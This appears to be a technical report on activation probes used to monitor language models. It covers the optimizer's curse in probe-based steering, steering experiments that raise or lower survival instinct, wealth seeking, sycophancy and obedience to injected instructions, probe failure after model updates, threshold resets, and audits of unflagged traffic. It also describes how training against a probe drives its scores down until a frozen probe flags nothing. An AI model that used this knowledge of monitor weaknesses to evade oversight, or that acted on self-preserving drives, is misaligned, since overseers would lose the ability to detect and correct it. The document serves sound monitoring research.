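If a probe is used only for monitoring, its errors don't affect what the model writes. In steering, a program may generate several continuations and keep the one the probe scores highest. This tends to select continuations whose scores are too high.

Suppose ten candidate sentences each have a 0.5 probability of leading to a refusal, and the probe's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.23, so the highest-scoring candidate will score about 0.73 on average, although choosing it gains nothing. The average overestimate is 0.08 with two candidates and 0.17 with five.

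James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that it can occur even if every estimate is unbiased. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose score equals its true value on average. No candidate has a higher true value, so the winner's average score is at least as high as its average true value.

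The problem shrinks only slowly as the candidates' true values move further apart. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. The option with the highest estimate is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original paper, even though it is the best option 73% of the time.

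If the probe overrates every continuation of a prompt by the same amount, their order stays the same, so the error does not affect which one is chosen. If the ten candidates' errors are only partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5, selection inflates the winner's score by 0.16 instead of 0.23.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the candidates' true probabilities vary as much as the probe's errors do, each score should move halfway to the average. When all the scores are equally uncertain, this makes the winner's predicted value realistic but doesn't change which candidate wins. Ben-Haim points out that the method also requires probability distributions, which someone must first obtain.

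### Run the model on the chosen option

Engineers who use an emulator to choose a wing design have the same problem, because the emulator often overestimates the performance of the wing with the best prediction. They therefore run the simulator on the chosen wing, add the result to the training data, refit the emulator and search again. They stop when the prediction for the chosen wing agrees with the simulator.

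A team can do the same for a probe by resampling the target model:

1. Let the probe choose among candidate sentences as it would in use.
2. From a sample of the chosen sentences, let the model finish its response ten times without further steering.
3. Compare the share of responses that show the behaviour with the probe's score.
4. Add these cases to the training data, retrain the probe, and repeat the test with new prompts.

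With one chosen sentence from each of 100 prompts, the average overrating would have a margin of error of about 0.04, small enough to detect an average of 0.23. The completions have to stay unsteered because the probe forecasts unsteered completions. If the program keeps choosing sentences, the final behaviour can differ from the forecast, so the team has to measure that behaviour separately.

### Steering by choosing sentences

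Kortukov and colleagues used their forecasting probes this way. For each sentence of a response, the target model writes ten candidates, and a small neural network scores each one from the model's activations. The program keeps the candidate with the highest forecast to increase the behaviour, or the lowest to reduce it. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed each behaviour for two of the four models.

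| Behaviour | DeepSeek 8B: less | Unsteered | More | gpt-oss-20b: less | Unsteered | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 5.1 | 46.2 | 88.9 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 60.2 |
| Wealth seeking | 15.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| Survival instinct | 22.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 | 34.7 | 51.8 | 63.3 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 29.0 | 70.2 | 89.5 | 3.3 | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| Following injected instructions | 28.2 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 94.0 |
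| Sycophancy | 13.8 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 86.7 |

Steering changed the behaviour in the intended direction in all 48 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. These results are based on what the models finally did, so overrated scores can't have inflated them. But the effect was sometimes too small to provide much protection. QwQ-32B followed injected instructions in 86.0% of responses without steering and in 77.7% with it.

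Kortukov and colleagues compared choosing sentences this way with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations as it writes. On the DeepSeek model, the two methods were about equally strong when activation steering was limited to settings that made fewer than 10% more responses break the required format. Activation steering raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, in 9 of 12 cases, compared with one for choosing sentences. On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three behaviours but ruined nearly all the output for the other three.

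Choosing among the model's own sentences usually preserves quality because the model could have written any of them anyway. But when Kortukov and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards wealth seeking, 18% of responses broke the required format, as did 15% when they steered the DeepSeek model towards sycophancy. Format and perplexity are narrow measures of quality that don't show whether the answers became less accurate or helpful. Generating ten candidates for every sentence takes a lot of computation, although generating just two still had a significant effect.

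### A good detector may steer badly

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested whether the direction that best detects a behaviour also steers it best. They trained several probes on Llama-3.1-8B for three behaviours, then added the probes' directions to the model's activations. One of their methods, difference of means, subtracts the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it.

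| Behaviour | Best detector on unfamiliar data | AUROC | Best direction for steering | Layer for detection | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.722 | Difference of means | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.774 | Difference of means | 20 | 6 to 10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | Attention probe | 19 | 6 to 10 |

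Bajwa and Poesio found that the best detector was never the best direction for steering, although they did not try steering with the last-token probes. On one set of deception examples, adding the logistic regression direction, which should point towards deception, made the model slightly less likely to call a transcript deceptive.

The table ranks steering by how much it changed the model's answers about whether a transcript showed the behaviour. Steering changed the model's own writing much less. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the strongest steering shifted the answers by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the model's new replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, the average rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On the two unfamiliar deception sets, the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points.

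Strong steering often made the text incoherent. One setting raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42 on unfamiliar maths questions, but coherence fell to 4.17 out of 10, and doubling the strength reduced coherence to 1. The study used one small model, 24 replies per setting and a judge that nobody had checked against human ratings. It also tested only whether steering could produce behaviours in conversations that lacked them, whereas an operator would usually want to suppress behaviours.

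A team that wants to steer a model with an approved detector should test the steered model's behaviour and the quality of its answers, and seek separate approval. The same applies to using a probe as a training signal, because the probe can lose its validity during training.

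## Test again after the model changes, and audit in use

An emulator is valid for one version of its simulator, so if an engineer changes the simulator's equations, someone has to check the emulator against new runs. Language models change more often than most simulators, because developers keep fine-tuning, compressing and replacing them. After each change, the probe may receive activations unlike its training data even if users send the same prompts. Prompts also change between updates, so a team has to audit the probe in use as well as test it at every update.

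### What an update does to activations

A change in the activations affects a linear probe's score, w·x + b, only through the component along w. An update can combine several kinds of change:

- A shift adds the same vector s to every activation, and therefore w·s to every score. The ranking stays the same, but more or fewer cases exceed the threshold.
- A rescaling along w spreads the scores out or squeezes them together. This also preserves the ranking but changes the error rates at the threshold.
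- A rotation turns the direction that separates positive from negative cases away from w by an angle θ. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between them.
- A change of features means that the model no longer represents the behaviour in the same way, and the old probe may then be beyond repair.

A moderate rotation lowers the AUROC only slightly. If the average scores of the two classes are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.921. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of that distance and lowers the AUROC to 0.890.

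These changes need not affect what the model writes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) studies networks that compute the same outputs even though their final hidden activations differ by a rotation, rescaling and shift. There is therefore no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's coordinates, so an old probe is more likely to still work on it.

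### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, which had been trained on general text but not yet as assistants. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger model, R1.

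The rotation in the table is the angle between the two models' "safety directions", each of which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. The AUROCs are for XSTest prompts of types the probe was not trained on, and the last column gives the change on the separate OR-Bench prompts.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Probe on base | Same probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Change on OR-Bench |
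|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
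| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

The old probe never lost more than 0.015 and improved in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It could improve because the successor models separate safe and unsafe prompts more cleanly than their base models do. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for truth probes trained from scratch on each version of the OLMo-3 models.

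For the distilled models, the cosine rule predicts that the old probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation that the successor's own probe achieves, but it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to w, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos treats this finding as exploratory, and it did not hold consistently for the chat models. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation is not specific to harmfulness. The angle predicted probe transfer poorly, so a team should measure the probe's error directly.

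The confidence intervals are still compatible with a loss of about 0.045 on one distilled model, and on OR-Bench some of these probes hardly beat a text-only classifier. The threshold was also less stable than the ranking. The probe flagged between 38% and 68% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts on the distilled models, compared with between 29% and 42% on the base models.

### Other updates do more damage

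Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B in 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. After quantisation, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, it fell that much in 43% of cases and ended below 0.70 in 14%. After QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model, it fell by 0.05 or more in 54%.

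The results also depended on what the probe detected. Drops of at least 0.05 occurred in 57% of cases for personal-information probes, 36% for harmful-request probes, 21% for high-stakes probes and 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos's favourable results also came from XSTest, so they may not extend to other behaviours. Detection at a strict threshold can fall sharply even when AUROC barely changes. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but their detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

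The information usually survived, since probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The team ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 damaged cases, although Duan counts a probe as repaired if it recovers only half the loss or exceeds an AUROC of 0.70.

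*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes whose performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A map of the same kind, with a shift added, restored the probes in all nine cases, but correcting for rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

### A stable AUROC can hide a broken threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table gives five of the tests.

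| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old | Harmful prompts caught, new | AUROC, old | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuning stage | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
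| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training stage | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is an average over many random splits, so it is not exactly 15.) An operator would soon notice that many false alarms. The change in the second row is more dangerous because the probe raised fewer alarms while missing more than twice as many harmful prompts.

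In the OLMo rows, most of the degradation seems to come from the first stage of fine-tuning, although the prompt format also changed at that stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across stages of other OLMo models. The base model's direction had a cosine of only 0.72 or 0.83 with the later ones, while the later ones had cosines of 0.998 or more with each other. A probe trained on a chat model may therefore hold up better after a small later update than a probe trained on the base model does after the first stage of fine-tuning. But this is not guaranteed, because the Mistral update in the second row started from a chat model.

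Shire and Kim corrected the false positive rate by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new 1% threshold. This brought the average rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine tests in their first group. The new threshold does not restore detection, however. For the first update in the table, the probe then caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. Realigning the activations, as Duan did, often left the false positive rate well off target, so a team that does this should reset the threshold afterwards.

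### Expressing a probe through stored examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to avoid the dependence on coordinates. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long vector u and calculate its angle to the corresponding vector v of each stored example:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

With 300 stored examples, the angle-based probe takes 300 angles as input, whatever the size of the model. After the experimenters fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 in AUROC on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one. The angle-based probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller model and at most about 0.01 on the larger one.

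Recomputing the stored examples with the updated model did not reliably help, and in several cases the losses grew, even though doing so would keep these angles unchanged if the whole space had rotated. Combining the layers may matter more, since angles from single layers, with the original stored activations, did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model.

Probes based on angles can also transfer between separately trained models. Ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although the two models have the same width and depth. Angle-based probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, provided the experimenters chose the source model whose probe transferred best to other known models. But a transferred probe for whether mathematical solutions were correct scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B,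 compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model. A team can't assume that a transferred probe works without testing it on labelled cases from the new model.

Leask and Al Moubayed instead rewrite a probe's weights as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, so that rotating, rescaling or shifting the activation space doesn't affect the probe. They find that these simple changes explain part of the probe's drop in performance after fine-tuning in some cases. Oracles trained only on original models could extract secrets from fine-tuned ones, so some content evidently stays readable after fine-tuning.

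### Run the same reference cases on every release

The simplest safeguard is a fixed set of cases that the team runs through every new version before release. It should include ordinary harmless prompts from the traffic used to set the threshold, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and labelled examples of every kind of attack that the approval covers. The team stores the prompts with their old scores and keeps them out of all training data. For each release it then does the following:

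1. Compute the false positive rate and the miss rate at the current threshold, separately for each kind of case.
2. If the ranking has held but the false positive rate has moved, reset the threshold and measure the miss rate again.
3. If the ranking has worsened, realign the activations or retrain the probe, set a new threshold, and test it on cases that played no part in the repair.

A test on 1,000 harmless prompts can detect only large changes in the false positive rate. If the true rate is still 1%, between 4 and 17 prompts will normally exceed the threshold. With 5,000 prompts the range is about 37 to 64, so a rise to 1.5% would usually be visible.

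Score distributions provide another check. Shire and Kim estimate the change in the false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless inputs before and after the update, treating the scores as normally distributed. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, while the threshold stays at 2.33. The threshold is then 1.52 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33, so the estimated rate rises from 1% to 6.4%.

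In the first group of updates, across all the layers tested, this check detected 92% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and passed 90% of the others. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold did about as well, at 94% and 89%. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much. A statistical test for any change in the distribution detected 97% of them but passed only 54% of the others.

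Average confidence is a poor metric to track. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated a small drift in the inputs to a safety classifier. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but its average confidence fell by only 14%.

The model stays the same between releases, so a change in the scores of live traffic normally means that the traffic has changed. The operator should separately track the share of requests flagged for each language, length and product. This will reveal new kinds of harmless traffic, but hardly ever new attacks. In the earlier example, the probe raised about 7,000 false alarms per million requests, and chance alone moves that number by up to about 170. If the number of attacks doubled from 100 to 200, the probe would raise only 91 more alarms, which is within that chance variation.

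### Review a sample of the requests that the probe did not flag

Reviewers can find the attacks that the probe misses in use only by reading requests it did not flag. Suppose they read 3,000 of a million unflagged requests, chosen at random, and find no attacks. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 unflagged requests could still be an attack, so the probe could have missed up to about 1,000 attacks. If the reviewers recognise only half of the attacks they read, that upper limit doubles to about 2,000.

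Reviewing more of the requests that score just below the threshold usually finds more attacks. To estimate the total, each attack found has to count for all the requests it represents:

estimated misses = sum over the attacks found of 1 / (chance that the review included that request)

Suppose 20,000 of the million requests score close to the threshold, and reviewers read 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 980,000. Each attack they find near the threshold counts as 10 attacks, and each one they find elsewhere counts as 980.

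The table covers two hypothetical cases in which the probe has missed 200 attacks. In one, 160 of them score near the threshold, and in the other, all 200 are spread evenly over the unflagged requests. The standard errors are for the estimated total, and the last column shows how many attacks could remain among the low scores if reviewers find none there.

| Reviews near threshold / elsewhere | Attacks found, most near threshold | Standard error | Attacks found, spread evenly | Standard error | Possible misses at low scores |
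|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 2,940 (random) | 0.6 | 258 | 0.6 | 258 | 1,000 |
| 700 / 2,300 | 5.7 | 146 | 0.6 | 289 | 1,300 |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | 16 | 201 | 0.6 | 438 | 2,900 |

If most of the missed attacks score near the threshold, sampling by score is clearly better than random sampling. Putting 2,000 reviews near the threshold finds the most examples for retraining, while putting 700 there gives the most precise estimate of the total number of missed attacks. But if the probe gives a new kind of attack the same low scores as harmless requests, the extra reviews near the threshold are mostly wasted, and the estimate is worse than with random sampling. The operator can't tell from the probe's scores which case applies, so a substantial part of the sample should still be random.

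A second model that doesn't use the probe's score can examine far more of the low-scoring traffic. Suppose a larger language model checks 100,000 random unflagged requests, catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless requests. People then need to check only about 300 cases. If none is an attack, the upper limit on misses falls from 1,000 to about 37. This assumes that the larger model also catches 80% of the attacks that the probe missed.

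### When to withdraw approval

A probe's approval should lapse automatically after certain events, so that nobody has to argue for a new test under pressure to release. Until the probe passes the new test, it can keep logging cases, but another method should decide which requests to block.

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, distillation or a new release | All reference cases, then the threshold |
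| Training that uses the probe's score as a signal | The full approval, with newly collected cases |
| A new system prompt, chat template or tokeniser | All reference cases, then the threshold |
| Quantisation or a change in numerical precision | Reference cases, as a quick check |
| A new product, language or much longer prompts | Error rates on labelled cases from the new traffic |
| The share of traffic flagged doubles or halves | A review of flagged and unflagged requests |
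| The audit finds an untested kind of attack, or too many misses | Miss rates for each kind of attack, including the new one |

Training a model against the probe needs the strictest response. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe's scores for harmful texts fell during such training until a frozen probe flagged none of them. The activations for harmful and harmless texts remained separable, so a newly trained probe could still have told them apart.

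Changes in how the operator runs the model are usually less serious. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested different batch sizes and numerical precisions. Probe accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points on prompts, but by up to 2.35 points while the model was writing. The change was larger during writing because small numerical differences can lead the model to choose a different word and continue differently from there.
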